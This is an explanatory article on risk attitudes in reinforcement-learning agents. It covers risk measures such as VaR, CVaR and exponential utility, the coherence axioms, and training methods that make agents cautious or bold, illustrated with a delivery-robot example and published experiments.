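# Explaining the risk attitudes of reinforcement-learning agents

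## What is a risk attitude, and how is it measured?

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software, called an agent, observes its situation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. The situation then changes and the agent acts again. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation. Its return is the total reward it collects over an episode, often with later rewards discounted, meaning they count for less. Training adjusts the policy to make the return high.

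Because the world contains chance, one policy can produce quite different returns from the same starting point. An action's return distribution is the set of returns that may follow it, with their probabilities. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises only the average of this distribution, which is fine for many purposes but may not be for a car. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, ask whether a passenger would be happy to hear that the car does not crash on average. Planning only for the worst case is no better, since a car whose goal is never to crash would never leave the garage.

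A risk attitude is how an agent trades average return against the spread or the extremes of its possible returns. A risk-neutral agent is indifferent to spread when the averages are equal. A risk-averse agent gives up some average return to avoid bad outcomes, and a risk-seeking agent gives some up for a chance of very good ones.

Economists measure an agent's risk attitude with two quantities. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the guaranteed return that the agent values as much as the gamble. The risk premium is the gamble's average return minus its certainty equivalent, which is the average return the agent would give up to avoid the uncertainty. The premium is zero for a risk-neutral agent, positive for a cautious one and negative for one that likes to gamble.

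### A robot with two routes

Suppose a delivery robot can reach its customer by two routes. The short route returns 10 with probability 0.95, but with probability 0.05 an accident makes the return −30. The long route always returns 6. The short route's average return is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 30 = 8, so a risk-neutral robot takes it.

The long route involves no gamble, so every sensible agent values it at 6. The robot's choice therefore depends on its certainty equivalent for the short route. If the risk premium is more than 2, the certainty equivalent falls below 6 and the robot takes the long route.

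A risk measure is a rule that reduces a whole return distribution, such as the two-outcome gamble, to a single number for the agent to optimise. Many such measures exist, and they give different results for this robot.

### Value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk

Value-at-risk (VaR) is the return at a chosen quantile. If the possible returns are ordered from worst to best, the VaR at α = 0.1 is the return at which the cumulative probability reaches 10%. For the short route, the worst 5% of outcomes are accidents and the rest are successful deliveries, so the VaR is 10. The long route's VaR is 6, so a robot that maximised VaR at this level would take the short route. VaR at this level ignores the accidents, and raising the damage from −30 to −3,000 would not change it.

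Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, trace the defect to what VaR measures, which is the smallest loss among the worst cases. It is more natural to measure the average loss in those cases, as conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) does. CVaR is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes, where α is the risk level. At α = 0.1, half of the worst tenth of outcomes are accidents and half are ordinary deliveries, so the CVaR of the short route is the average of −30 and 10, which is −10.

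The same reasoning works for any α of at least 0.05. The accidents fill 0.05 of the tail and successful deliveries fill the rest, which gives

CVaR = [0.05 × (−30) + (α − 0.05) × 10] / α = 10 − 2/α.

The short route is worth 8 at α = 1, where its value is the plain average. It is worth 6 at α = 0.5, 2 at α = 0.25 and −30 at α = 0.05, and it stays at −30 for any smaller α because the tail then contains only accidents. The long route is worth 6 at every α. So the robot takes the short route when α is above 0.5 and the long one when α is below it. This makes 0.5 its switching level, the risk level at which the preferred action changes.

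*On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002) proves that, for any distribution, CVaR varies continuously with α and never rises as α shrinks. VaR can jump, as it does for the short route, where it drops from 10 to −30 as α passes 0.05. If a designer using CVaR changes α slightly, the robot's valuation of each route also changes only slightly, though its choice of route may still change.

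Most algorithms compute CVaR from a different formula, which Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000) introduced in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk* for financial portfolios. For a return Z it reads

CVaR = sup over η of { η − E[(η − Z)₊] / α },

where (η − Z)₊ is the amount by which Z falls short of η, or zero if it does not. One way to read it is that the agent picks a target η, gets credit for the target, and then pays a penalty of 1/α for every unit by which the return misses it. The best target turns out to be the VaR. For the short route at α = 0.1 that is η = 10. A successful delivery has no shortfall, an accident has a shortfall of 40, and the expected shortfall is 0.05 × 40 = 2. The formula gives 10 − 2/0.1 = −10, as before. Other targets do worse: η = 6 gives −12 and η = 0 gives −15.

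A third formula is very common but wrong for this robot. It defines CVaR as the average of all returns at or below the VaR. The VaR is 10, and every possible return of the short route is at or below 10, so the formula averages the entire distribution and gives 8, which again fails to reflect the danger of an accident. The formula fails because the probability of a return at or below 10 is 1, not 0.1. In a continuous distribution, no single value has positive probability, so the probability of a return at or below the VaR is 0.1 and the formula is correct.

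Acerbi and Tasche fixed this in 2001 by subtracting the contribution of any probability beyond the 0.1 tail. In this example, the probability-weighted sum of returns at or below the VaR is 8. The excess probability is 0.9, all at a return of 10, so we subtract 9 and divide the resulting −1 by 0.1 to get −10. With simulated episodes, it is easier to sort the returns and average the lowest tenth.

This mistake is easy to make and still appears in current work. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) defines CVaR as the conditional average for any bounded return, without requiring continuity. The paper's method is unaffected because it is derived from the formula with η. But a fixed penalty for a crash or a fixed bonus for arrival puts this kind of lump of probability into a return distribution, so someone who codes the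 textbook definition directly to make an agent cautious may not succeed.

### Three alternatives

A simple approach is to score each route by its average return minus λ times the variance. The variance of the short route is 76, so its score is 8 − 76λ, and the robot switches to the long route once λ exceeds about 0.026. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026) reports that manufacturing and process control still prefer this objective because it has one parameter and engineers already think in terms of process variability. But variance penalizes returns above the average as much as those equally far below it. Suppose a third route returned 6 with probability 0.95 and 46 with probability 0.05, which also gives an average of 8 and a variance of 76. This route is never worse than the long route and occasionally far better, yet with λ above about 0.026 the robot would still choose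 the long route's certain 6.

Exponential utility belongs to the older tradition of expected utility, in which an agent passes each return through a curve and averages the results. A straight line makes the agent neutral, a curve that flattens out (concave) makes it risk-averse and one that steepens (convex) makes it risk-seeking, as Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018) set out in *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*. With an exponential curve the certainty equivalent has a neat form,

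(1/β) ln E[exp(βZ)],

in which negative β means caution, positive β means boldness, and β close to zero returns the average. At β = −0.1 a delivery contributes 0.95 × e⁻¹, about 0.35, and an accident contributes 0.05 × e³, about 1.00. The logarithm of the sum is 0.30, and dividing by −0.1 gives a certainty equivalent of about −3.0. The rare accident supplies nearly three quarters of the sum. Unlike CVaR, though, this measure gives every outcome some say, including the best.

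A drawback is that the effect of a given β depends on the units of reward. At β = −0.02, the robot values the short route at about 7.0 and takes it. If a programmer multiplies every reward by ten but leaves β and the streets unchanged, the robot values the short route at about −150 and the long one at 60, so it takes the long route.

*Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) gives a small example of how this measure affects an agent's choices. The agent moves on a grid with six targets at varying distances, and each target gives either a fixed reward or one of two equally likely rewards. Under ordinary discounting, the risk-neutral agent chooses a target that gives 70 or nothing, a moderately cautious agent chooses 40 or 10, and a more cautious one chooses a certain 20. All three agents switched targets when given a different discount function, which discounts more steeply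 early on and less steeply later. An observer who saw only the choice of target could not tell caution from a preference for early or late reward.

Distortion measures leave the returns as they are and change the weights. They rank the outcomes from worst to best and give some positions in the ranking more weight than their probability. CVaR is a distortion measure that gives equal weight to the lowest fraction α of outcomes and gives the rest none. A smoother measure, named after the actuary Shaun Wang, shifts every position along a bell curve by a fixed amount. A shift of −1 raises the accident's weight from 5% to about 26%, which makes the short route worth about −0.4, while a shift of +1 lowers the weight to under 0.5%. Dabney and colleagues also tried a weighting curve from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people choose between gambles. Earlier researchers had fitted the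 curve's parameter to human subjects, so this is the only measure here whose setting comes from data on people. It is neither consistently cautious nor consistently bold.

### What coherence demands

With so many measures available, mathematicians in finance asked which properties any reasonable one should have. The result was a list of four axioms, and a measure that satisfies them all is coherent. For returns, where a higher value is better, they come to this:

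- **Monotonicity.** If one gamble never returns less than another, whatever happens, its value is at least as high.
- **Translation invariance.** Adding a sure amount to every return adds that amount to the value.
- **Positive homogeneity.** Multiplying every return by ten multiplies the value by ten.
- **Sub-additivity.** The value of two gambles together is at least the sum of their separate values, so that spreading risk never looks harmful. (The name comes from the version for losses, where the inequality points the other way.)

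CVaR satisfies all four. VaR violates the last, as the delivery robot example shows. At α = 0.08, one trip by the short route has a VaR of 10. If two robots take this route and their accidents are independent, the chance of at least one accident is 9.75%. This is more than 8%, so the VaR of the pair is −20, whereas the VaRs of the two separate trips add up to 20.

| Measure | Example setting | Value of short route | Robot switches route at | Axioms it breaks |
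|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaR | α = 0.1 | 10 | α = 0.05 | sub-additivity |
| CVaR | α = 0.1 | −10 | α = 0.5 | none |
| Average − λ × variance | λ = 0.05 | 4.2 | λ ≈ 0.026 | monotonicity, homogeneity, sub-additivity |
| Exponential utility | β = −0.1 | −3.0 | β ≈ −0.034 | homogeneity, sub-additivity |
| Wang distortion | shift −1 | −0.4 | shift ≈ −0.36 | none, if the shift is negative |

Distortion measures pass or fail according to their weights. *Policy Newton methods for Distortion Riskmetrics* (2025) gives the condition as a concave distortion function, which for returns amounts to saying that a worse position in the ranking never gets less weight than a better one. (Majumdar and Pavone's own table has mean-variance failing translation invariance as well. That looks like an error: a constant added to every return raises the average by that constant and leaves the variance alone.)

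Acerbi and Tasche took the strictest position and declined to call an incoherent measure a risk measure at all. Majumdar and Pavone applied the argument to robots and added two axioms, which say that combining gambles that rise and fall together does not reduce risk, and that only the distribution of outcomes matters. They cited a theorem that every measure satisfying all six axioms is a weighted mixture of CVaRs at different risk levels, which largely explains why CVaR is so widely used. They also pointed out a weakness. Spreading risk makes sense for two robots or two separate errands, but much less for a humanoid whose cost adds up the tilt of its torso and the direction of its gaze, because it cannot do one without the other.

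Monotonicity is the hardest axiom to give up, since an agent that breaks it can reject an option that is better in every circumstance. Homogeneity matters whenever engineers rescale rewards. Sub-additivity seems more open to dispute for a single agent on a single task. These are arguments about how a rational assessor should behave, and neither paper tests whether the people who ride in the car or live near the robot would accept the axioms. Dabney and colleagues note that human choices regularly violate one of the axioms of expected utility.

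### Why CVaR cannot seek risk

CVaR equals the average return at α = 1 and approaches the worst possible return as α falls towards zero, so it can represent risk neutrality and risk aversion but not risk seeking. Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, treat CVaR, cautious exponential utility and mean-variance as members of one family. No member of this family values a gamble above its average, so the risk premium is never negative.

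A risk-seeking agent therefore needs another measure. *R2L*, a paper on reliable control, calls risk-seeking policies "opportunistic" (*R2L*, 2025) because they emphasise favourable but rare events. Exponential utility becomes risk-seeking when β changes sign. At β = 0.1, the short route is worth about 9.5, more than its average of 8. The Wang distortion becomes risk-seeking with a positive shift. Another option is to mirror CVaR by averaging over the best fraction of outcomes. Suppose the accident probability on the short route rises to 0.125. The average drops to 5, and a risk-neutral robot now takes the long route for 6. The best half of outcomes still consists entirely of successful deliveries, so a robot that maximised the average over that half would value the short route at 10 and keep taking it.

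### Conventions that clash

Different papers use the same symbols with opposite meanings. The first is α, which some papers set to 0.05 for the worst 5% of outcomes and others set to 0.95, as a confidence level. Suppose the delivery robot is documented as using "CVaR at 0.95". If 0.95 is the fraction of outcomes in the average, the short route is worth 7.9 and the robot is almost risk-neutral. If it means the worst 5%, the short route is worth −30 and the robot avoids it.

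The second arises when papers measure costs instead of returns. Majumdar and Pavone use costs, where large numbers are bad, so their CVaR averages over the upper tail and a cautious robot minimises it. Applied to returns, upper-tail CVaR is the bold measure from the delivery example above. Finance reports risk as a positive loss. In Acerbi and Tasche's notation, the short route has an expected shortfall (their name for CVaR) of +10 at α = 0.1, which means an average loss of 10 over the worst tenth of outcomes. The VaR of the return was also 10, but there the number meant a gain.

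Papers also differ on the sign of β. In the formula given earlier, a negative β makes the agent cautious. Moghimi and colleagues put a minus sign inside the exponential, so a positive β makes it cautious. Mortensen and Talebi do the same in an earlier paper, *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025). They note the ambiguity and collect their definitions in an appendix because of it. At β = 0.1, the short route is worth −3.0 under their convention and 9.5 under the other, so the robot's choice of route depends on the convention.

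## How is an agent trained to be cautious or bold?

A risk measure defines which policy is best, but a training algorithm still has to find that policy. There are three main ways to train a cautious agent. Policy gradient methods can train the agent on only its worst episodes. Distributional agents estimate the bad outcomes of each action separately from the good ones. A third kind of algorithm adjusts its estimates more when an outcome is worse than expected than when it is better. Researchers have tested all three in simulation. With small changes, the same methods train an agent to seek risk.

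### Learning from the worst episodes

A policy gradient method adjusts the policy directly. The policy is usually a neural network that gives each action a probability. The agent runs a batch of episodes, and the algorithm then makes the actions from high-return episodes more likely and those from low-return episodes less likely. The CVaR version, which dates from 2015, adds a filter:

1. Run N episodes with the current policy and record their returns.
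2. Find q, the return at the α-quantile of the batch.
3. Discard every episode with a return above q.
4. Give each remaining episode the weight R − q, where R is its return. The weight is zero or negative, and the algorithm makes the episode's actions less likely in proportion to its size.

Suppose the delivery robot currently takes each route half the time and trains on batches of 400 episodes with α = 0.05. An average batch contains 200 short trips, of which ten end in an accident. The robot learns only from the worst 20 episodes, which are the ten accidents and ten of the long trips, so q is 6. The long trips get a weight of 0 and the accidents get −36, so the short route becomes less likely, as it should.

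With α = 0.02, the algorithm keeps the eight worst episodes. All eight are accidents, so q is −30, every weight is zero, and the policy does not change even though the robot has just had ten accidents. The cause is again a lump of probability. The CVaR at this level is −30 whether accidents happen in 2.5% of episodes or 2.4%, so no small change to the policy improves it. A lucky batch with seven or fewer accidents would raise q to 6 and restart learning for one step.

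An agent is unlikely to escape by luck when its worst returns are all equal over a fraction of episodes larger than α. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) calls this a tail barrier and proves that the chance of escape falls exponentially with the difference between the two fractions. If the worst quarter of returns are equal, α is 0.05 and a batch has 400 episodes, the chance of escaping within a million training steps is below one in ten million. Earlier analyses often overlooked the problem because they assumed continuous rewards.

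Greenberg and colleagues also built a maze in which this happens. The agent earns 16 points for reaching a target and loses one point per step, up to 32. The short path crosses a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard takes an average of 32 points. The expected loss to the guard is 6.4 points, less than the agent would lose by taking the detour. The short path therefore has the better average return, but the long path has the better CVaR at α = 0.05.

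At the start of training, about 70% of episodes reached the target by the short path and 10% by the long one. CVaR training soon discouraged the short path, and the share of long-path episodes rose to as much as 50%. But none of these long-path episodes was ever among the worst 20 in its batch, so the algorithm never learned to prefer the long path. After about ten training steps, the worst 20 episodes in most batches had all met neither the guard nor the target and had all returned −32, so the gradient was zero. The final agent's average return and CVaR were both −32, while an ordinary risk-neutral agent had an average of 4 and a CVaR of −63. Greenberg and colleagues call this failure "blindness to success". Neither larger batches nor starting from a trained risk-neutral policy fixed it.

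Their remedy has two parts. Training begins at α = 1 and lowers α gradually, so that the algorithm learns from successful episodes early on, and a sampler makes the guard appear more often and charge more. The gradual schedule was not enough by itself, because the agent learned the short path first and was no longer taking the long path by the time α was low. With both parts, the agent took the long path and reached an average return of 2 and a CVaR of −7. Its average return was 2 points lower than the risk-neutral agent's, but its average over the worst twentieth of episodes was 56 points higher. The drawback is that the designer must control the training conditions, which is much easier in a simulator than on a street.

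### Making every episode count

A method from January 2026 needs no such control. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) uses the fact that CVaR at level α is the average of the VaRs at all levels from 0 to α. The method trains the agent on a weighted mixture of CVaR and this average. The two are equal, so the mixture does not change the goal. But the agent can estimate VaR step by step, from each state to the next, so it can learn from every step of every episode.

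To estimate the 10% quantile, for example, the algorithm raises its estimate by 0.1 of a small step when an outcome is above it and lowers it by 0.9 of a step when an outcome is below it. These changes balance when a tenth of outcomes are below the estimate. The same signal trains the policy, so a good outcome makes an action slightly more likely and a bad outcome makes it much less likely. Successes therefore count again, though less than failures. The algorithm keeps a running total of rewards to work out which quantile applies at each state.

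Luo and Delage compared this method with several others on three tasks they had altered to make caution easy to recognise. They ran each method ten times, with only 20 episodes per batch.

- **A maze with a random reward on the short path (α = 0.1).** The ordinary CVaR gradient learned from two episodes per batch and never found a reasonable policy. A 2025 method called return capping, which ignores the part of any return above a ceiling, did reach high returns. But it did not find the cautious path in every run, even though the researchers gave it the ideal ceiling. The new method found the path quickly and kept to it.
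- **A simulated moon landing with random bonuses and penalties on the right-hand side (α = 0.2).** Only the new method came close to landing on the left every time.
- **A balancing task with noisy rewards in one region (α = 0.2).** The ordinary CVaR gradient was cautious but slow. Return capping scored well without consistently avoiding the noisy region, and the new method managed both.

These tasks are small, and nobody has proved that the quantile part converges from an arbitrary starting point. A designer can fade out the quantile part late in training, which leaves the ordinary CVaR gradient and its guarantees. *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) replaces batches with a single continuous run, but its CVaR applies to the cost of one period, not the return of an episode.

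Another option is to replace CVaR with a risk measure that gives every episode some weight. An expectile is the point at which weighted shortfalls balance weighted gains. With equal weights, it is the average. If shortfalls have a weight of 0.9 and gains 0.1, the expectile of the robot's short route is about −2.9. An accident falls 27.1 below this value and a delivery is 12.9 above it. The two sides balance because 0.9 × 0.05 × 27.1 and 0.1 × 0.95 × 12.9 are both about 1.2. Expectiles are coherent when the weights favour caution.

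Patel, Gupte and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning with an expectile-based objective*, derived a policy gradient for this measure and tested it on simulated robots. They judged the agents by average return as well as by risk, with a surprising result:

| Training objective | Reaching arm | One-legged hopper | Balancing pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | −28.5 | 340 | 997.9 |
| CVaR, worst tenth | −28.1 | 350 | 965.0 |
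| Expectile, weight 0.65 on shortfalls | −18.3 | 1,000 | 947.0 |
| Expectile, weight 0.9 on shortfalls | −20.5 | 1,055 | 999.6 |

On all three tasks, the most cautious expectile agent had a higher average return than the agent trained to maximise average return. Patel and colleagues suspect that the unequal weights helped the learning, but they have no theory to explain it. The hopper result needs particular care because the risk-neutral algorithm was a basic one that never learned to hop properly, and the returns of the most cautious expectile agent had a standard deviation of 656.

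### Learning the whole return distribution

A distributional agent learns the return distribution of each action and then compares the distributions. The implicit quantile network, which Dabney and colleagues introduced in 2018, is a neural network that takes the current situation and a fraction between 0 and 1 as inputs. For each action, it outputs the return at that quantile, so an input of 0.5 produces the median. Training works much like the quantile estimation described above. After each step, the algorithm adds the reward to a randomly chosen quantile of the next action's discounted return, then moves the network's estimates towards the sum in unequal steps.

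To act, the agent draws 32 fractions at random, averages the corresponding returns for each action and picks the action with the highest average. If it draws the fractions evenly from 0 to 1, each result is roughly the action's plain average return, and the agent is risk-neutral. If it draws them only from 0 to 0.1, it estimates the CVaR at α = 0.1. On the short route, about half of these draws would give −30 and the rest 10, so the average would be close to the CVaR of −10 calculated earlier. Other ways of drawing the fractions produce the Wang measure or the prospect-theory curve.

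The agent also has to choose cautiously during training. Each return distribution depends on what the agent does next, so a network trained with risk-neutral choices estimates the returns of an agent that will keep making risk-neutral choices. Greenberg and colleagues tested this in their maze with an older distributional agent. When the agent was cautious only after training, its average return was −32 and its CVaR was −39. When it was also cautious during training, both were −32, the same result as the failed CVaR policy gradient. The network had learned from all the episodes, but the agent still chose actions based on low returns and, like the policy gradient, missed the long path.

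Distributional agents have done better in other experiments. Dabney and colleagues trained theirs on six Atari games with several risk settings and compared the ordinary average scores. Both cautious settings improved on the risk-neutral one, by a large margin in *Asterix* and *Assault*. The more cautious setting, CVaR at α = 0.1, lost some performance in *Q\*bert* and *Space Invaders*. The prospect-theory setting performed about as well as the neutral one, and a risk-seeking setting did significantly worse than neutral in three of the games.

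Although caution is defined as giving up average return, a cautious agent can outscore a risk-neutral one when training is imperfect. No policy has a higher average return than the best risk-neutral policy, but a risk-neutral agent that has not found that policy can lose to a cautious one whose bias happens to suit the task. Dabney and colleagues suggest that caution may help an agent stay alive longer, which in many games means more points, though they leave the question open. The agents also learned from discounted returns, while the game scores count every point equally, so a risk-neutral agent was not maximising exactly what the researchers measured.

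How much average return an agent gives up by being cautious depends heavily on how well the training works. In the guarded maze, the agent that learned properly gave up 2 points, while those that were blind to success gave up 36. On Atari, caution raised the average return. A designer who sees a cautious agent with a low average return should check whether it learned the task before blaming the risk level.

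### Learning more from bad surprises

The third method needs only a small change to an ordinary learning algorithm. Many agents store an estimate, V, of the return from each situation. After every step, they calculate a surprise, δ, which is the reward plus the discounted V of the new situation, minus the V of the old one. They then add a small fraction of δ to the old situation's V. This fraction is called the learning rate. Good and bad surprises count equally, so V settles at the average return.

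Delétang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, changed the update to

V ← V + 2 · (learning rate) · σ(βδ) · δ,

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. At β = 0 the curve has the value ½, the factor of 2 cancels it, and the rule is the ordinary one. When β is negative, a bad surprise makes βδ positive and a good surprise makes it negative. The combined factor 2σ(βδ) then lies between 1 and 2 for bad surprises and between 0 and 1 for good ones. A positive β does the opposite and makes the agent bold.

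Suppose the robot values the short route at 6 and β is −0.1. A delivery is a surprise of +4 and gets a factor of 0.80. An accident is a surprise of −36 and gets a factor of 1.95. When we multiply each surprise by its factor and its probability, deliveries push the estimate up by 3.05 times the learning rate and accidents push it down by 3.50 times the learning rate. The estimate falls and settles at about 5.3, so the robot prefers the long route.

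If returns follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), V settles exactly at the certainty equivalent under exponential utility, which is then the average return m plus β/2 times the variance. The proof compares a good surprise with a bad one of the same size δ. The good surprise is exp(−2δ(V − m)/variance) times as likely as the bad one, and the rule gives it exp(βδ) times as much weight. These two factors cancel when V = m + β × variance/2. This value does not depend on δ, so surprises of every size cancel at the same V.

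The result does not hold for other distributions. At β = −0.1, exponential utility values the short route at about −3.0, far below the rule's 5.3. This is because the rule can never multiply a surprise by more than 2, while exponential utility gives an accident e³, or about 20, times the weight of a zero return. At β = −0.05, the two lead to different routes. Exponential utility values the short route at 4.5, so the robot should avoid it, but the rule's value settles at about 6.4, so the robot takes it. The rule gives too little weight here to rare disasters, which are what people usually want a cautious agent to avoid.

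Delétang and colleagues found a similar bias when they drew samples from a uniform distribution, although the estimates still rose steadily with β. Their agents in a gridworld and a two-option gambling task also became bolder as β increased. So the sign and order of the β settings seem more trustworthy than their exact values. Learning can also be slow, either because β is large or because a poor starting estimate puts most surprises on the flat part of the curve near zero. The right β depends on the scale of the rewards, so a designer has to find it by trial and error.

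An older rule, from 2002, multiplies good surprises by 1 − κ and bad ones by 1 + κ, where κ is a fixed number. For a single gamble like the short route, its estimate settles at an expectile, which has a clear meaning of its own but no exact link to exponential utility.

More recent work tries to learn exponential utility itself for any distribution. The usual approach fits exponentials of the values, which is numerically unstable when the values are large. *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning with Itakura-Saito Loss* (2025) proposes a different error function to avoid this instability. In *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, Granados and Pacheco (2026) avoid representing the exponentials explicitly and report more stable training on risky versions of simulated robot tasks. *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (2026) presents the first Q-learning-style algorithms for exponential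 utility in problems with discounting. Q-learning is a standard method that learns a value for each action. The paper proves that its algorithms converge, but only for problems small enough to keep the values in a table.

### Rewarding rare successes

A designer may want a bold agent because it explores better. If an agent succeeds once in a thousand episodes and does moderately well in the rest, training on average return mostly strengthens the moderate behaviour. The success then becomes rarer still, until the agent never produces it again and cannot learn from it.

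One remedy is to reverse the CVaR policy gradient. *ReLU to the Rescue* (2023) describes a 2019 method that updates the policy only on episodes whose reward is above a chosen quantile. But the quantile can be set too low. If only one episode in a thousand succeeds, the best tenth of a batch still consists almost entirely of mediocre episodes.

*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, September 2026) presents TailRL, a method that uses all reward thresholds at once. For rewards between 0 and 1, let p(τ) be the probability that an episode's reward exceeds the threshold τ. The average reward is the area under p(τ), while TailRL maximises the area under log p(τ). Because of the logarithm, raising a probability from 1% to 2% adds as much to this area as raising it from 50% to 100%, so high thresholds that the agent rarely passes have a large influence.

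In practice, the algorithm runs several episodes from the same starting point and divides one unit of credit at each reward threshold among the episodes that pass it. Suppose three episodes earn a reward of 0.2 and a fourth earns 1. All four share the credit up to 0.2, so each gets 0.05. The fourth also gets the remaining 0.8, for a total of 0.85. That is 17 times as much credit as each of the others gets, compared with 5 times under ordinary training. The algorithm then subtracts the average credit from each episode's share, which makes the fourth episode more likely and the others less likely.

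Ramasubramanian and colleagues tested TailRL on language models, among other systems. In a text maze, they varied how often the starting model found a shortest path, from about 1% of attempts down to 0.01%. TailRL learned reliably from the weakest starting models, but GRPO and RLOO, two standard methods that maximise average reward, did not. The three methods performed similarly when the starting model often succeeded.

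In another test, a small language model had to rewrite slow programs to make them faster. An incorrect program earned nothing and a correct one earned its speed-up, so copying the original reliably earned 1. Before training, only 2.1% of attempts were both correct and faster. Models trained with GRPO and RLOO learned to copy, so more than 98% of their programs were correct, but their average reward was just under 1. The model trained with TailRL wrote more incorrect programs but earned an average reward of 2.92. Counting only the best of 1,024 attempts at each test problem, the average speed-up was 7.7 times for TailRL and slightly below 1 for the others. As with caution on Atari, training for something other than the average reward led to a higher average reward.

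Ramasubramanian and colleagues distinguish TailRL from risk-sensitive methods that fix one risk level. TailRL has no such setting, but it still has a risk attitude, and the number of episodes per starting point controls how bold it is. With one episode the objective is the plain average, and each additional episode gives more weight to the best results. Adding episodes usually just makes training less noisy, but here it also makes the agent bolder. For the delivery robot, suppose an accident scores 0, a delivery by the short route scores 1 and the long route scores 0.9. A risk-neutral designer would accept the short route as long as fewer than 10% of trips ended in accidents. With 16 episodes, always taking the short route scores higher on TailRL's objective than always taking the long one, up to an accident rate of almost 29%.

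The effect of giving rare successes extra weight also depends on where the randomness comes from. In the program-writing test, the reward for a given program is fixed, so a rare success comes from something the model wrote and can learn to write again, and extra weight on it teaches a skill. An accident-free trip on the short route is partly luck, so extra weight on it teaches the robot to gamble. Greenberg and colleagues relied on the same distinction when they trained their maze agent on unusually bad conditions while still letting it learn from its best strategies. The distinction may also help explain why the risk-seeking Atari agents did not explore better, although Dabney and colleagues had expected them to, but nobody has tested this explanation.

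## What do cautious and bold agents do differently?

In a 2021 DeepMind simulation, cautious agents kept away from water that bold agents walked right beside. Delétang and colleagues trained the agents on a small grid with a goal and some water, using the learning rule that gives good and bad surprises unequal weight. Reaching the goal earned 1 point and ended the episode, which otherwise lasted 25 steps. Each time step in the water cost 1 point. At every step, the wind had a 50% chance of pushing the agent one square in a random direction, so an agent walking along the water's edge would be blown in about once every eight steps.

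The researchers tested five values of β, evenly spaced from −0.8 (the most cautious) to 0.8 (the boldest), for 1,000 episodes each. The cautious agents took the longest route, well away from the water. The neutral agent took a middle route, and the bold agents took the shortest, right next to the water. The routes were even easier to tell apart with the wind switched off.

The share of time spent in the water rose steadily with β, but average return was highest for the neutral agent. The most cautious agent spent the least time in the water but did not always reach the goal, so its average return was slightly lower. A user could not tell from a low average return alone whether an agent was too cautious or too bold, but could tell from the time it spent in the water.

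Caution can also affect when an agent does something. In *Mini-Batch Risk-Averse Deep Q-Learning*, Patel and Ruszczyński (2026) simulated an underwater robot that collects data at some points and delivers it at others. Each move incurs a larger penalty when the robot carries more data, and an accident can destroy the robot at any step. To make the robot cautious, the algorithm draws two possible next situations for each move and learns from the worse one. The cautious robot avoided long journeys with a large load by delivering at the nearest available point, which meant a few extra stops.

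Patel and Ruszczyński tested the robots on 300 new maps. The table shows the average reward, with the average shortfall in brackets. An episode's shortfall is how far its reward falls below the average, or zero if it does not.

| Policy | No accidents | 5% accident risk per step | 10% accident risk per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 229 (742) | 127 (211) | 38 (122) |
| Cautious | 220 (719) | 129 (186) | 52 (112) |
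| Fixed rule | 62 (805) | −67 (212) | −98 (119) |

Without accidents, the cautious robot had about 4% less average reward and a slightly smaller shortfall. With accidents, it had a higher average reward and a smaller shortfall. Training had only approximated accidents by discounting later rewards, so the tests with accidents differed from what the robots had learned, and caution protected against that difference. The fixed rule compares distances and the size of the load with a threshold. Patel and Ruszczyński call it conservative, but it had by far the lowest average reward and, without accidents, the largest shortfall, so caution can greatly reduce an agent's reward without protecting it.

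### Measuring the risk premium

An agent's route shows whether it is cautious, and the risk premium measures how cautious it is. Suppose a user can change the return of the delivery robot's long route, which involves no risk. If the robot takes the long route when that return is above 2 and the short route when it is below 2, its certainty equivalent for the short route is 2. The short route's average return is 8, so the risk premium, the difference between the two, is 6. A robot that maximises CVaR at α = 0.25 would behave this way.

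Delétang and colleagues ran a test like this with a two-armed bandit, a task in which the agent repeatedly chooses between two options. One option always gave the same reward. The other gave a random reward from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and precision ρ = 2, where precision is 1 divided by the variance. The fixed reward and μ changed between episodes, and the agent had 20 rounds to learn about them. They recorded the agent's choice in the last round, when it had no reason to try an option just to learn more.

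We can work out what premium to expect if the agent knows μ and makes a single choice. Under exponential utility, the certainty equivalent is (1/β) ln E[exp(βX)], where X is the random payment. To find the expectation, we multiply exp(βx) by the Gaussian density and complete the square in the exponent:

βx − (ρ/2)(x − μ)² = βμ + β²/(2ρ) − (ρ/2)(x − μ − β/ρ)².

The last term describes another Gaussian with the same precision, which integrates to 1. The expectation is therefore exp(βμ + β²/(2ρ)). Taking the logarithm and dividing by β gives

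certainty equivalent = μ + β/(2ρ).

The risk premium is μ minus this value, or −β/(2ρ). At β = −1 and ρ = 2, it is 0.25, so the agent should accept a fixed payment up to 0.25 below the gamble's average. At β = 1, the premium is −0.25, and the agent should gamble unless the fixed payment is more than 0.25 above that average.

An agent that has to learn μ faces extra uncertainty. At β = −1, the premium is about 0.27 if the agent has tried the gamble ten times and draws the right conclusions, but about 0.42 if it gave up after one try. Part of what looks like a strong dislike of risk may therefore be due to a lack of experience.

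Apart from two surprises, the agents behaved as expected. As β increased, the fixed payment they valued as much as the gamble rose from below the gamble's average payoff to above it.

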